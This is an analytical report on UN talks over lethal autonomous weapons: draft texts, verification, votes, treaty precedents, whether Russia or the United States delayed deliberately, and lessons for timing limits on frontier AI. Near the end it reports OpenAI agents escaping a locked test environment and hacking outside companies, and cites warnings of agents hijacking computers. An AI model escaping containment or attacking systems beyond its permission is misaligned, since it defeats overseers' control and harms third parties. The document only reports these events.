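The cut that drew the most attention is the hardest to find in the drafts. IANS reports the removal of a provision that would have required humans to review AI-identified targets before an attack. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, summarising the same Post article, says the provision covered "certain" targets. The December draft has no such clause. In the nearest passage, states are asked to ensure that a human assesses legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of the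 functions that identify, select and engage targets. Human Rights Watch and the ICRC described the July paragraph on human control in some detail, but neither mentioned a check on each target.

A general duty to check each target would also have been odd in this document. If an operator reviews every target before the attack, the weapon no longer selects and engages targets without human intervention, so it falls outside the definition. The rule would in effect have banned everything the text covers. Yet on 3 September Russia called the revised draft a step in the right direction, and the American delegate said its prohibitions and regulations were well addressed. The Post's sources may have been describing a narrower clause, for certain targets only, or a weakening of the duty to have a human assess the law. The drafts support a weakening of that duty better than the claim that the two countries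 removed a check on every target.

The Americans had a legal argument for their edits. Their delegate said on 3 September that the remaining work was to state accurately which passages reflected existing law, since states belong to different treaties. In den Bosch acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the terms in the paragraph on predictability as agreed terms of humanitarian law. That is a reason not to present them as existing law, but a poor reason to remove them from a list of useful measures, because a new instrument is supposed to be able to add to existing law.

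### Procurement and jamming

Joining a ban is harder for a state that has already bought autonomous weapons, because it gives up stocks, production lines and trained units as well as the option of having such weapons. Turkey, whose state-owned company makes the Kargu-2, showed this interest in the September talks when it asked for the record to state that nothing in the report affects legitimate research, development and industrial activities.

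An army could comply with a rule that an operator must choose each target just by disabling or replacing software, which costs much less than scrapping its drones. A treaty could also allow time for the change, as the 1997 landmine treaty did by giving each party four years to destroy its stocks. Purchases are therefore a serious obstacle to a ban on the whole weapon, but a smaller one to a rule about how it selects targets.

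Jamming makes dependence on autonomy harder to give up, because it affects whether the weapon works at all. If a rule required an operator to stay in contact with the weapon until impact, a commander facing heavy jamming would see it as a ban on attacking.

A treaty doesn't have to contain that rule. With terminal guidance, a person can still choose the target before the link fails. Jamming is a strong argument for autonomy mainly when the target is far away and moving, because nobody can mark it before launch and the link may fail before the drone arrives. Ukraine's Hornet drones attack supply roads more than 100 miles away under roughly those conditions.

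Use in war has strengthened the case for autonomy. Before 2022, a government could say that autonomy might help under jamming. Ukraine can now point to drones that kept attacking after losing contact, and other armies have noticed. A rule requiring a person to mark the particular vehicle to be attacked would prevent some of their long-range strikes. They would lose much less than if they gave up all autonomy, but a country fighting for survival may still consider the loss serious.

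### Verification after a software update

A ban on autonomous target selection would be harder to verify than a limit on missiles or bombers, which inspectors can count or cut up. Inspectors would have to establish what a drone's software can do and whether that remains true after they leave.

Suppose a state shows an inspector 1,000 drones that require an operator to approve each target. She copies the software from 20 of them, tests it, and confirms that the drones do not attack without approval. She also records the software's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. The next week the army loads an update that skips the approval step. The hardware is the same, so satellite pictures and a second count would not reveal the update. Only another software inspection could detect it, and the army could reload the old version before she came back.

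More intrusive methods could help, such as surprise checks, computers locked to run only approved software, or tamper-resistant logs of every attack. But each would require a state to reveal how its weapons recognise targets and how they might be fooled. Turkey said in September that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data, and other states are likely to agree. The December draft sensibly called for states to review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, but each state would conduct its own review.

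Some limits are easier to check than others. Investigators could see from the hardware that the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia had no antennas for communicating with an operator. If a rule required every armed drone above a certain range to carry a working link, violations would therefore leave physical evidence. Such a rule would prevent armies from building drones that nobody could call back, although a drone with an antenna could still choose its own target.

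States have agreed other weapons treaties even though compliance is hard to inspect. The blinding-laser protocol has no inspectors, and the landmine treaty relies mainly on states' own reports, along with monitoring by campaigners. Those treaties work without much inspection because violations leave recognisable evidence. A doctor can examine a soldier's burnt retina, and a deminer can dig up a mine and read its markings. The wreckage from a drone strike, as in Libya, does not show whether a person or the machine chose the target. Removing traceability from the September text therefore matters for enforcement as well as safety, because records of how a weapon reached its decision are among the few things that could show which of them chose it.

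### The votes in New York

Judging by votes in the UN General Assembly and its First Committee, which handles disarmament, support for rules on autonomous weapons did not fall as the wars went on. A fall would be expected if repeated use were making states in general more tolerant of these weapons.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | What the resolution did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Asked for a report on states' views |
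| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Set up informal consultations |
| General Assembly session, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Called for negotiations on rules |

The figures come from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, CIVICUS's *Killer robots* and The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*. Small differences between them mean little, because the figures reflect different stages of the UN's procedure and some delegations miss votes. The change in what states voted for is more important. In 2023 they asked for a report, and in 2026 nearly the same number called for negotiations.

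The composition of the minority changed more than its size. Russia and Belarus voted against all three resolutions. India and Mali opposed the first but not the last. Israel and North Korea abstained in 2023 but voted against in 2026, when the United States joined them. In 2025 the United States and Russia had both voted against a broader resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 to 5 with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Use in war alone does not explain why the United States moved to voting against, because the wars in Ukraine and Gaza were both already under way in December 2024, when it was not among the opponents.

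China abstained in 2023 and 2026. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told AFP that China had kept up a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

Support also grew inside the weapons convention. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counted 66 parties to the convention that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. After the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in all, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. Both counts come from campaigners, but they are based on public positions.

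A majority of the parties could probably start negotiations without consensus, but one state could probably still block the result. Under Article 8 of the convention, a state can propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN Secretary-General then asks all the parties for their views. Stop Killer Robots argues that if at least 65 agree, he must convene a negotiating conference open to every state. The 70 supporters would be enough if they all replied as their public statements suggest. But Article 8 also requires states to adopt new protocols in the same way as the convention, which they adopted by consensus in 1980.

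The votes are good evidence that most governments have not come to accept autonomous weapons, but weak evidence that a ban would restrain the states most likely to use them. If 163 states joined a treaty but Russia, the United States and Israel did not, most of the weapons discussed in this comparison would remain unregulated, except where the treaty's members refused to buy, sell or host them.

### Landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers

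States have previously banned weapons that were already in wide use. By the 1990s, armies had laid anti-personnel landmines in dozens of countries. In May 1996, the parties to the CCW could agree only to tighten restrictions on the mines. That October, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside the convention. They finished the treaty within a year, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. The treaty's parties have since destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines.

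Cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area, were banned after a similar course of events. Israel used them heavily in southern Lebanon in 2006, and unexploded bomblets went on killing civilians after the ceasefire. When the CCW's review conference that November did not agree to negotiate a ban, Norway began separate talks. States adopted the treaty banning the weapons in Dublin in May 2008.

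Both cases show that a weapon's use in war does not make a ban impossible. Use helped these campaigns because doctors could examine the victims, journalists could photograph them, and fragments identified the weapon. Autonomous weapons have not yet produced that kind of evidence. Campaigners object to software selecting targets, and the way these weapons are used hides whether it did. Tetiana Bubynets, the student killed in Zaporizhzhia, may be the nearest case, but even there the public cannot check whether software selected the target.

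The two treaties also show the limits of a ban without the main military powers, since the United States, Russia and China never joined either one. Russia and Ukraine, neither of which has joined the cluster munitions treaty, have both used cluster munitions since 2022. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had done without landmines for years, but left the landmine treaty by early 2026. They feared an attack by Russia, which was using landmines, and decided they might need them too.

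By contrast, states banned blinding lasers in October 1995, before any army had come to depend on them, although a few armies were developing them and a Chinese company was already offering one for sale. The protocol they adopted forbids lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but not the lasers that armies use to measure distances and guide bombs. Even with this narrow definition, it prevented a new kind of weapon from spreading. A ban that exempts existing autonomous weapons could therefore still be useful if it covers weapons that armies would otherwise build.

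Rebecca Crootof, an American legal scholar, doubted that the laser precedent would help. In *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015), she argued that armed forces had already fielded autonomous weapons and that a ban was unlikely to succeed. In a shorter essay the same year, she compared them with weapons that states had banned. She argued that a ban is more likely when a weapon has limited military value, other weapons can do the same job, armies have not yet integrated it and states can define it clearly. Autonomous weapons met these conditions poorly, unlike blinding lasers.

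Crootof wrote before any of the wars compared here. If she was right, a total ban was already unachievable before autonomous weapons were used in them. Her argument is strongest against a ban on every weapon that selects its own targets, since that would include the Harpy and the Phalanx. It is weaker against a ban on weapons that select people as targets, which far fewer armies had fielded by 2015.

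Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists, argued in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021) that campaigners had modelled their strategy too closely on the successful campaigns against landmines and blinding lasers. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many objects, so campaigners have nothing as concrete as a mine to stigmatise. The argument that machines cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers could also weaken as the software improves. Rosert and Sauer thought the campaign should put more weight on human dignity and ask states to accept a positive duty to keep human control over the use of force.

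The talks have since moved partly in the recommended direction. The September elements require control and human judgement, though states disagree about what this means in practice. The elements do not mention ethical considerations, where an argument from dignity would most naturally have fit.

### A total ban, an anti-personnel ban and a two-tier treaty

A ban on all autonomous weapons was unachievable before the fighting of 2020, because armed forces already relied on some of them. Even the ICRC does not ask for a total ban. The wars gave states another reason to refuse one, but probably changed the outcome very little.

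A ban on autonomous weapons that target people is the closest equivalent to the 1995 laser protocol. The ICRC's proposed wording would prohibit any autonomous weapon that is "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The quoted phrase comes almost word for word from the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty, so states have already accepted the idea for one kind of weapon. Of the four systems compared earlier, the ban would cover only a Kargu-2 searching for people by itself. The Harpy targets radars, a Hornet-type drone targets vehicles even if people are inside them, and Lavender is not a weapon.

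The ICRC's reasons for this ban go beyond the battlefield. Police forces could acquire the weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary, and armed groups could obtain or modify them. The case for acting early is strong, because the published record contains no confirmed attack in which a weapon selected a person by itself. But Ukrainian companies already sell modules that recognise infantry, and an army short of soldiers has obvious uses for them. Further use in war could hurt this ban's prospects more than those of the other two designs. Compliance would also be hard to verify, since adding people to a list of recognised targets may take only a software update.

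A two-tier treaty is the most attainable of the three. On 3 September Switzerland said it would judge the text partly by whether it still clearly prohibited some systems and effectively regulated others, and the United States said it was largely using the same criteria. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute argues that talk of "ban or bust" hides such possibilities, and that some governments value even a non-binding text as a step towards later rules. But if the treaty's first tier prohibits only weapons that cannot comply with existing humanitarian law, states can join without giving up anything they were entitled to use.

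Use in war has therefore affected the likely content of a two-tier treaty more than the chance of getting one. More governments now support negotiations, but armies that rely on drones have stronger reasons to resist specific limits. A treaty would still be worth having if it banned autonomous weapons that target people, required a person to set tight limits on the time and area of other attacks, and made armies keep records that investigators could read. Without that ban, a state could sign the treaty and still build weapons that target people, the only kind of autonomous weapon that states still have a realistic chance of stopping before it becomes common.

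## Whether delay was a deliberate strategy

Campaigners accuse several military powers of stalling the Geneva talks so that autonomous weapons would become accepted before rules existed. Four days before the Seventh Review Conference, an official quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) blamed years of stalemate largely on states "weaponizing" the consensus rule.

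No government is known to have admitted delaying the talks as a deliberate strategy, and nobody appears to have published an internal document that shows one did. Any argument that one did must therefore rely on what states said and did in the talks, and on whether other explanations fit their conduct equally well.

### Opposing, slowing and gaining

Much of the evidence that critics cite supports a weaker claim than deliberate delay. A state can oppose a treaty without slowing the talks, if its delegates state their objections and let the meeting move on. It can also slow the talks for reasons unrelated to autonomous weapons, or benefit from a delay it did nothing to cause.

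Votes and public statements are enough to show that a state opposed a treaty, but showing that it slowed the talks requires procedural evidence, such as a blocked agenda, lost meeting days or a proposed timetable much longer than the work requires. A state gained from the delay if it tested, bought or sold a weapon that a realistic treaty would have stopped.

Showing that a state delayed the talks as a deliberate strategy also requires evidence of purpose. The best evidence would be a government's instruction to its delegates to hold out until the weapons were in service. Without one, a pattern of conduct could still suggest intent. For example, a state might say it is too early for rules, then give a new reason to refuse them once the weapons exist. This would be more suspicious if the state blocked work only on autonomous weapons and cooperated on everything else.

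Alan Bloomfield, an international relations scholar, introduced the term "norm antipreneur" in a 2016 article for a state or other actor that defends existing rules against a new norm proposed by a "norm entrepreneur". He argued that antipreneurs usually have the advantage because the rules they defend are already in place and institutions offer many opportunities to block a change. Their advantage is especially large in the CCW, where they need only withhold consent.

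Russia and the United States both fit Bloomfield's term, but it describes a role and reveals little about motive. A government might oppose a new protocol because it sincerely thinks the present law is good enough or because it wants time to deploy its drones.

The motive for delay that critics suggest is also weaker than they imply. A state can keep its weapons without delaying the talks, by refusing to join a treaty, as Russia and the United States did with landmines. Delay can still help such a state by preventing a treaty among other states that would stigmatise the weapons and discourage buyers.

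### Russia

Russia has argued against new limits since the expert group first met. In a November 2017 working paper, it said that the lack of working examples made the weapons difficult to discuss, and that earlier pre-emptive bans were a poor precedent for such a broad and little-understood class of weapons. In a 2021 paper, it said that existing international law already restricted the weapons enough, and it opposed both a binding instrument and a moratorium.

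At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate said his country's position "remains unchanged", according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. He saw no "convincing arguments" for preventive restrictions or prohibitions. In his view, autonomous weapons have big advantages that could reduce the harm done in war. He accepted that human control is important for complying with humanitarian law, but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes.

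The 2017 argument that there were no working examples of such weapons is weaker now. If it had been Russia's main reason, Russia should have reconsidered its position when the weapons appeared, especially as it is reportedly testing some of them in Ukraine. But Russia has also consistently argued that existing law is sufficient, and that argument does not depend on whether the weapons exist. Russia could have held both views from the start.

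Russia's procedural conduct is stronger evidence that delay was deliberate. In November 2023 it objected to observers, such as campaign groups, participating in the convention's annual meeting. The whole meeting then took place in informal mode, and delegates negotiated the final document behind closed doors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, reports that Russia objected again a year later, refusing to confirm the rules of procedure unless the meeting restricted observers.

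Russia explained its objections on the opening day of the September 2026 preparatory meeting, in remarks that the United Nations transcribed automatically. Its delegate said that observers had abused the 2022 and 2023 meetings to make far-fetched political accusations against states. He argued that the rules do not automatically entitle non-governmental organisations to speak in plenary sessions. He said Russia would accept the rules for this one meeting if observers kept to their specialist subjects and accused nobody, but that otherwise the decision to confirm the rules would be void. He hoped that states would settle the matter before November.

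They did not, and on 16 November Russia blocked the review conference's agenda. The Straits Times reported that talks stopped before noon and that six hours later the conference president, Julien Thöni, was still trying to end the deadlock. Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the session, and no other state supported the demand, according to the German news agency DPA, cited in IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Thöni had already told Russia in September that states speak before observers by long-established practice. If DPA described the demand correctly, Russia held up a conference that meets once every five years over a fairly small change in the speaking order.

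On the Thursday, Russian delegates repeatedly demanded changes to the draft report, some of them to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. Diplomats involved in the negotiations told The Guardian that Russia had stalled deliberately and had not acted in good faith. RBC-Ukraine and Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* both retell the Guardian article, so they do not independently confirm the diplomats' account.

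Russia clearly slowed the November conference, probably on purpose, but its motive is less clear. Campaigners suggested to AFP, whose report The Straits Times carried, that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. That would explain why it focused on observers, who are the most likely to make such criticism. This motive is different from delaying until the weapons become accepted.

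Russia also obstructed work on other weapons. Its use of the consensus rule kept the conference from reviewing the protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, a repost of an article by the German technology site heise online. In September Russia had rejected any new work on explosive weapons in populated areas. A country at war could have reasons to avoid all these subjects, so the pattern does not point to a plan specific to autonomous weapons.

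The disputes also took up less of the expert group's time than expected. States gave the group its drafting mandate at the informal 2023 meeting, and it met for the full ten days in each of the next three years. Russia could have vetoed the group's report in September 2026 but accepted it. If Russia had wanted to prevent any agreed text, that was its best chance. But a weak text followed by more talks would also suit a state seeking delay.

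Anna Nadibaidze offers another explanation in *Great Power Identity in Russia's Position on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). She examined what Russia said and wrote in the talks from 2014 to 2022 and concluded that its position followed from its identity as a great power, particularly its promotion of a multipolar world and its wish to be recognized as an equal participant in global affairs.

Her account explains some conduct that a plan to delay does not. Russia praises the CCW, where it has the same veto as the United States, and resents criticism there from non-state organisations. But public statements show how a government wants to be seen, and Russia could want both recognition and time to develop its weapons. The study also predates most of the reported tests of self-targeting drones in Ukraine.

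### The United States

The United States has opposed a binding treaty but has offered non-binding alternatives. In December 2021 Josh Dorosin, an American official, told the expert group that the best way forward was "a non-binding code of conduct", according to NDTV's *US Rejects "Killer Robots" Agreement; Proposes Code Of Conduct At UN*. The delegation later argued that a non-binding text would do much to clarify what international law requires, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*.

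In 2023 the United States, Britain, Japan and several other countries gave the expert group draft articles based on existing humanitarian law. That February the US government also published a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which dozens of states had endorsed by the end of the year. A state that wanted only to delay the talks would have had little reason to write either document.

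The five-year timetable that the United States proposed in November 2026 is harder to explain. It was for non-binding guidelines, which need no ratification, and the expert group had agreed on a detailed set of elements two months earlier. The American declaration of 2023 won broad support in less than a year, though it was less specific and states that disliked it could ignore it. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected the proposal and said that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months, RBC-Ukraine reports. States negotiated the treaty banning cluster munitions in about that time, but Russia and the United States did not take part, and no consensus rule gave either one a veto.

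In September the American delegate, who is not named in the transcript, had said that the new mandate would almost certainly have to last several years because the legal and technical work would be more detailed than before. The delegate also asked for more sessions each year and for subgroups of specialists. More sessions would speed up the work, so the request counts against the idea that the United States simply wanted to waste time.

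Another American proposal comes closer to what critics suspect. The delegate wanted states to voluntarily exchange information about how they apply humanitarian law to these weapons, so that their practice could "directly inform" the instrument. The longer the drafting takes, the more practice will accumulate, most of it from states that already have the weapons. Delay could in this way turn use into a standard. But the delegate presented the exchanges as a way to build confidence and transparency, and India, which does not share all of Washington's interests, asked for something similar.

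The United States eventually accepted two years, though it could have vetoed that as easily as Russia could. The diplomats who complained to The Guardian about Russia said the Americans had looked for a statement everyone could accept. The five-year proposal may have been a starting point for negotiation.

The American government also changed during the talks, which overlapped with four presidential terms. Its delegation resisted binding rules under both parties, but the United States began voting against the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons only after December 2024. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) links the American stance to wider doubts about international law under President Trump. Just before the conference, Secretary of State Marco Rubio warned against "quoting laws to men with swords", though he was not talking about autonomous weapons.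 General hostility to treaties would explain the American votes even if the United States had no plan for these weapons.

### Israel and India

In May 2025 Human Rights Watch named Israel, India, Russia and the United States as the most notable states that had exploited the consensus rule to block proposals for a binding treaty. Israel and India both opposed such a treaty, but there is much less evidence that either slowed the talks by other means.

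Israel said little about its reasons in September 2026. Its delegate praised the expert group's report, stressed that the report did not prejudge the nature of the elements, and offered to continue the discussion under "future mandates". In October Israel voted against the resolution calling for negotiations. Its companies sold loitering munitions throughout the talks, but a treaty might not have stopped those sales, because an operator normally chooses the target of a weapon like the Harop. Israel therefore gained less from the delay than its exports suggest.

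India openly asked for more time. In September its delegate supported a mandate that would let the group continue its deliberations "in a structured and systematic manner", and warned against stigmatising new technology or impeding legitimate research. He also said that states "inhabit different security realities", an understandable position for a country that has border disputes with both China and Pakistan.

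India's position seems to have softened. It criticised the idea of a binding agreement in 2021 and voted against the 2023 resolution, but it did not vote against the October 2026 resolution. A state waiting for its own weapons to become accepted would have had little reason to soften its position then.

### China, France, Germany and Britain in November 2026

News reports contradict one another about these four countries. According to RBC-Ukraine and Antena 3, The Guardian reported that Britain, France and Germany opposed new binding law, and that China was among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to. WGCU listed France and Germany among at least 50 states calling for a strict timetable to agree on binding rules. The Guardian's account also seems inconsistent, because it says that European and NATO states supported a protocol or were willing to.

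Germany's position is the clearest. After the conference, its foreign ministry told heise online that Germany was ready to take part in negotiations on a binding CCW protocol that could win consensus. The ministry did not rule out supporting a different mandate, and it considered the 2028 deadline important. So Germany did not oppose binding rules, but it was prepared to accept a weaker outcome.

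France took a similar position in September. Its delegate said the new mandate could be to negotiate a future instrument, but acknowledged that others disagreed and offered to work on a mandate everyone could accept. According to HeadTopics, France was seeking support during the conference for a mix of binding and non-binding rules. A reporter could describe that as support for binding rules or as a retreat from them, which may explain some of the contradiction.

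Britain was more reserved. In September its delegate wanted a way forward that could "command broad support", but did not call for negotiations or a binding text. The British government had long said that existing humanitarian law was enough. The Guardian's description of Britain as an opponent of new binding law is therefore plausible, although the September statement did not reject such law outright.

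China has not clearly supported a binding protocol. In September it favoured the "continuous development of rules" within the convention and a mandate acceptable to all, but did not say whether the rules should be binding. It abstained in the October vote. Under the definition in China's 2018 position paper, a system would count as an autonomous weapon only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started. A ban based on that definition would have affected very few real weapons. China can therefore say that it wants rules without committing itself to broad or binding limits.

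China, France and Britain made their September statements about ten weeks before the conference and could have changed their delegates' instructions in the meantime. None of the reports accuses any of the four countries of obstructing the proceedings.

### Explanations that need no plan

Russia, the United States and other states say that humanitarian law already covers these weapons, and some of the delegates in November agreed. A state that believes this should not mind writing the existing law down, so its willingness to do so is one test of its sincerity. Brazil holds that existing law prohibits weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit, and in September it complained that the expert group's final text failed to recognise this prohibition.

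The test is less decisive than it looks because, as the Americans pointed out when defending their edits, states belong to different treaties. The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I of 1977, which contains some of the most detailed rules on protecting civilians.

A government may doubt that its rivals would obey a treaty, particularly one that inspectors could not verify. This doubt explains why Japan and South Korea insisted in September that the major powers must take part. It explains the American preference for guidelines less well, since a voluntary text would restrain China or Russia even less than a treaty. But a government that expects its rivals to cheat may prefer a voluntary text, which would leave it as free as they are.

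Disagreement about what to regulate held up the talks for years. The American delegate said in September that a common description of the weapons had "long eluded us". Once the group agreed on one, definitions became a weaker excuse for waiting, but some hard questions remained. The United States wanted more work on when states should review a weapon again after modifying it. France, which was open to negotiations, also listed that question as unresolved, so the Americans did not invent it to gain time.

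Some delays had financial or practical causes. The expert group's first session, planned for August 2017, was cancelled because states had not paid their contributions, and the group did not meet until November. Brazil, now a leading advocate of a treaty, owed the most. In 2020 the pandemic reduced the group's meetings to a single week.

Finding people to run the meetings was difficult too. Reaching Critical Will reports that the 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and had no general debate because its Ugandan president had accepted the job on condition that the meeting be short. The Non-Aligned Movement was supposed to nominate a president for the 2026 review conference but had no candidate. The parties endorsed Thöni as president only in June, less than five months before the conference opened. The military powers did not plot to cause either problem, but together the two left less time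 to prepare for the conference.

The CCW decides by consensus and is slow on most subjects. Its newest protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003. Proposals to restrict mines other than anti-personnel mines failed about two decades ago, and New Zealand still calls the issue "unfinished business". In 2011 the United States and other military powers backed a protocol that would have restricted cluster munitions without banning them. Supporters of the existing ban blocked it because they considered it too weak.

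Given that record, talks on autonomous weapons would probably be long even if nobody were planning a delay. But experienced diplomats know that consensus talks tend to be slow, and a state that wants delay can get it by insisting on consensus. Russia said in September that discussing autonomous weapons in any other forum would be "counterproductive". Such insistence is weak evidence of an intent to delay, because many supporters of a treaty said much the same.

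### Why supporters stayed

Supporters of a treaty could have left the CCW and negotiated elsewhere, as states had already done for landmines and cluster munitions. Stop Killer Robots wanted to do this for autonomous weapons after the talks failed in December 2021. Diplomats gave the familiar reply that a ban that the producers did not join would be of little use, according to Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021). Supporters took part in informal consultations at the General Assembly in 2025, but kept the drafting in Geneva.

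In 2026, when a majority of parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) called for negotiations, South Africa and Brazil still wanted to keep the talks there. South Africa wanted a clear negotiating mandate but warned that moving the talks elsewhere would deepen divisions. Brazil called the CCW the best path to meaningful rules but added that states could not postpone those rules indefinitely.

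Panama's delegate complained that some states had turned consensus into "a power of a veto" and suggested exploring Article 8 as a route to a negotiating conference. Panama wanted to cut the expert group's meetings to five days a year if the new mandate merely repeated the old one. In November, supporters accepted the two-year mandate rather than try Article 8.

Supporters of limits judged that a late agreement with the main producers was better than an early one without them. Their decision does not excuse Russia's tactics, but it means that opponents could not have prolonged the talks by themselves. According to the Los Angeles Times, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, blamed part of the delay on his own profession, telling the Associated Press, "Diplomats are very slow."

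### A verdict for each state

The last column of the table gives the conclusion on the full accusation, which is that a state prolonged the talks so that autonomous weapons would become accepted before rules existed.

| State | Opposed a binding treaty | Slowed the talks | Gained from the delay | Delayed to win acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Yes | Yes, especially in November 2026 | Probably, if it has tested self-targeting drones as reported | Plausible, but only inferred |
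| United States | Yes | It proposed a slow timetable, then accepted a shorter one | Probably, by keeping its options open while it planned large purchases | Only inferred, and the evidence is weak |
| Israel | Yes | Little evidence beyond its opposition | Unclear | No direct evidence |
| India | Yes in 2021 and 2023, less clearly by 2026 | It asked for more time | Unclear | No direct evidence |
| China | It avoided committing itself | Little evidence | Probably, by keeping its options open | Its ambiguity fits, but shows no intent |
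| Britain | Probably | Little evidence | Unclear | No direct evidence |
| France and Germany | No, but they would accept less | Little evidence | Unclear | No direct evidence |

A state's gains from delay are poor evidence that it intended the delay. Ukraine has benefited from the lack of rules at least as much as Russia, since it has tested a drone that selects its own targets and relies heavily on terminal guidance. Yet The Guardian counted Ukraine among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to support one, and nobody accuses it of prolonging the talks.

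If any state was trying to win acceptance for the weapons by waiting, the votes in New York suggest it has had little success with other governments. Delay may have worked better inside armed forces, as their members came to see the weapons as normal.

The sessions planned for 2027 will give better evidence of intent. The United States said that it needed time to work out how existing law applies and when a modified weapon needs a new review. Its request will look sincere if it brings draft provisions on these points to Geneva in March, but the five-year proposal will look more like deliberate delay if it brings none and asks for another extension in 2028. Russia has said that its objection is to accusations by observers. States could test that by offering it a compromise on speaking rights before the first session and seeing whether it then lets the work begin.

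## What the case implies for the timing of limits on frontier AI

Governments have only begun to discuss international limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but they have discussed limits on autonomous weapons since 2013. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a paper on global AI governance, traces the first efforts at global AI regulation to the military field and describes progress there as halting at best. The Geneva talks therefore provide one of the few long records of states trying to regulate a form of AI while companies and armies were still developing it.

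### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge described a dilemma facing anyone who wants to control a new technology. Early on, people can change the technology fairly easily, but they know too little about its harms to choose the right controls. By the time they understand the harms, companies, workers and users depend on the technology and resist changes to it. Chesterman (2023) applies the dilemma to AI and concludes that the question about emerging technologies is when to regulate them, not whether to.

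In 1900, for example, a city could easily have restricted cars because few people owned one, but nobody knew what the exhaust from millions of cars would do to the air. By the time scientists understood smog, people had moved to suburbs that they could leave only by car.

The weapons talks mostly illustrate the later stage of Collingridge's dilemma, when people understand a technology's harms but struggle to control it. Ukraine now relies on drones that finish an attack without their operator, and the Pentagon is building a command around autonomous systems. But the talks do not follow Collingridge's sequence exactly, because lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle at the start. In 2013 a UN special rapporteur had already called for a moratorium on robotic and AI weapons. Few armies then had weapons that selected people as targets, so giving them up would have been a small sacrifice.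 Even so, states did not agree to do it. The dilemma assumes that early control is possible, but under a consensus rule a single government can block it at any stage.

Poor foresight also did some harm. The 2013 mandate left out programs like Lavender, and a treaty written in 2014 probably would have too, though it could still have banned weapons that select people as targets.

The talks also show how limits can be put off as premature until it is too late to set them. In 2017, Russia objected that there were no working examples of autonomous weapons to discuss. In 2026, it was reportedly testing some but still saw no reason for new limits. States that agree to wait for evidence should therefore decide in advance what evidence would be enough.

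### Acting early or waiting for evidence

Few authors have used the weapons talks to argue about the timing of limits on frontier AI. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines eight arms-control and environmental agreements for lessons, but not the CCW. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, connects the talks with frontier AI companies, but his subject is their military contracts. Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher who founded the Future of Life Institute, campaigns on both autonomous weapons and frontier AI. After the November conference, he complained that states were content to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year", the Los Angeles Times reported.

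The main argument for acting early is that some harms may be impossible to reverse. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how environmental rules often lagged behind new technology and then caught up. For example, countries put millions of polluting cars on the road before they began cleaning them up. According to the article, this approach succeeded only where the environment could withstand the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible damage.

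Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, doubts that limits on AI can be delayed as safely. He warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months, AI agents pursuing the wrong goals could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. He thought "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time well. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and rules that slowed every developer could protect its position. But his concern had some basis. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*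 (2026).

People who would rather wait can point to the same uncertainty. Shen (2026) writes that the social effects of AI are notoriously hard to foresee in its early stages, and argues that its rapid development and opacity make Collingridge's dilemma worse. An early rule could restrict the wrong thing and deprive people of useful medicines or cheaper services. A government that waits can also still regulate later. Chesterman notes that many people thought China's relaxed approach to personal data gave its AI companies a great advantage, yet China adopted laws in 2021 and 2022 that closely followed principles found in the European Union.

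*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a narrower case for putting off international rules. It recommends that the United States concentrate on domestic governance first, because chances for international cooperation may be brief and a country that already has working rules is more likely to take them.

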